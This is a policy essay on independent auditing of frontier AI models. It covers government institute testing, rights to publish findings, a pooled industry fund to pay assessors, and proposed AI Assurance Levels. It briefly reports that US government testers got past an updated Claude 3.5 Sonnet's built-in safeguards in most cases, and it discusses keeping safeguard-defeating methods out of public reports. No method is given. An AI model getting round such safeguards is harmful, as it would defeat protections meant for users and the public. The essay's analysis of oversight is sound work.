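American proposals have focused more on auditors than on publication. In their 2025 versions, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. A register can help companies find competent auditors and help the public complain about bad ones, but it doesn't create a right to see a company's records or to publish what they contain.

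Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor that reports only to the board can still be useful, since directors can stop a release. But people outside the company learn nothing from the audit unless someone publishes the findings, and hiring an auditor doesn't oblige anyone to publish them.

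### Tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Neither body needs the companies' money, and both can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a private evaluator would struggle to obtain.

The British institute said in 2024 that it would publish some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It keeps the details of its methods secret so that companies can't prepare for the tests. The American institute, under its earlier name, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It promised the companies feedback on safety, but the announcement didn't mention a right to publish.

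The institutes have nevertheless published some unflattering results. In November 2024 they jointly reported that the American testers had got past the built-in safeguards of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases.

Government testers still depend on the companies for access, because either side can leave a voluntary agreement. They may also have their own reasons to withhold findings. The journal editors warned in 2001 that government sponsors, too, might censor studies that seemed to contradict current policy. A government promoting its country's AI industry could dislike a critical report as much as the company does.

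The institutes can also influence other evaluators' standards. In 2026 an international network of them completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping good records. These are technical matters that would give an evaluator little help in negotiating a contract.

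ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from the Canadian institute, is more useful for that purpose. In it, the institute asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. The post does not list commercial secrecy as a ground for withholding material, so an evaluator could cite it against a company that wants to remove a fact only because it is embarrassing.

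The post also suggests giving different readers different levels of detail. An evaluator could leave a method of defeating safeguards out of a public report but send it to a government institute. If contracts allowed the same for trade secrets, a second group of experts could check whether the withheld evidence supported the conclusions, but the companies would have to trust one more organization with their secrets.

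### A common fund for assessors

Private evaluators still need money, and direct payment ties each one to the company it examines. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. The low end of that range is 25 times the cost of the computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation.

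Suppose an assessor earns $4 million a year, half of it directly from one company. If that company dislikes a report and stops hiring the assessor, the assessor loses $2 million. If the $4 million comes instead from a fund to which five companies contribute equally, the assessor loses $800,000 when the offended company stops contributing, and the other four would notice. As long as the company keeps contributing, it can't punish the assessor financially.

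The proposal has two difficulties. Pooling money among competitors may raise antitrust problems, so Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The companies may also all prefer lenient assessors. If the fund's managers depend on the companies' continued support, they could gradually select lenient assessors for the whole industry, whereas a single company could previously do so only for its own models.

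A fund also can't supply access. Even METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, depends on them for that. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors need sufficient access, and suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments to protect the company's models. They also want a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Without those penalties, a company could pay its full contribution and then turn away the assessor the fund had chosen.

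### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much an auditor was able to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At AAL-1, roughly the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor makes still fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

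They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at the top two levels are not yet possible and will need new technology and better organization.

METR's report on GPT-5 shows why such a label would help. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which it could not fully verify. A reader told only that an independent group had tested the model might have assumed that METR had checked everything itself.

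However, a higher level doesn't give the auditor more freedom to publish. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies give the public a summary or a redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators read the whole text. An AAL-4 audit could therefore produce a very reliable conclusion with almost no public evidence. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic had some of this problem, because deeper access led to more redaction.

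Their other proposals would do more for the auditor's independence. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait before starting the new job. A new body, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At present, auditors mostly risk losing access if they are too harsh, so the threat of losing accreditation would give them a reason not to be too lenient.

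Accreditation might exclude small groups that ask awkward questions, because a large evaluator can meet the paperwork and security requirements more easily than a two-person laboratory. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and that the number of auditors might grow faster than their competence. Several contributors to their paper work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that could gain work or influence if auditing became routine.

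Even a good audit can go out of date within days if a company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Someone would have to monitor the conditions after the auditors left, and much of the information needed would be inside the company.
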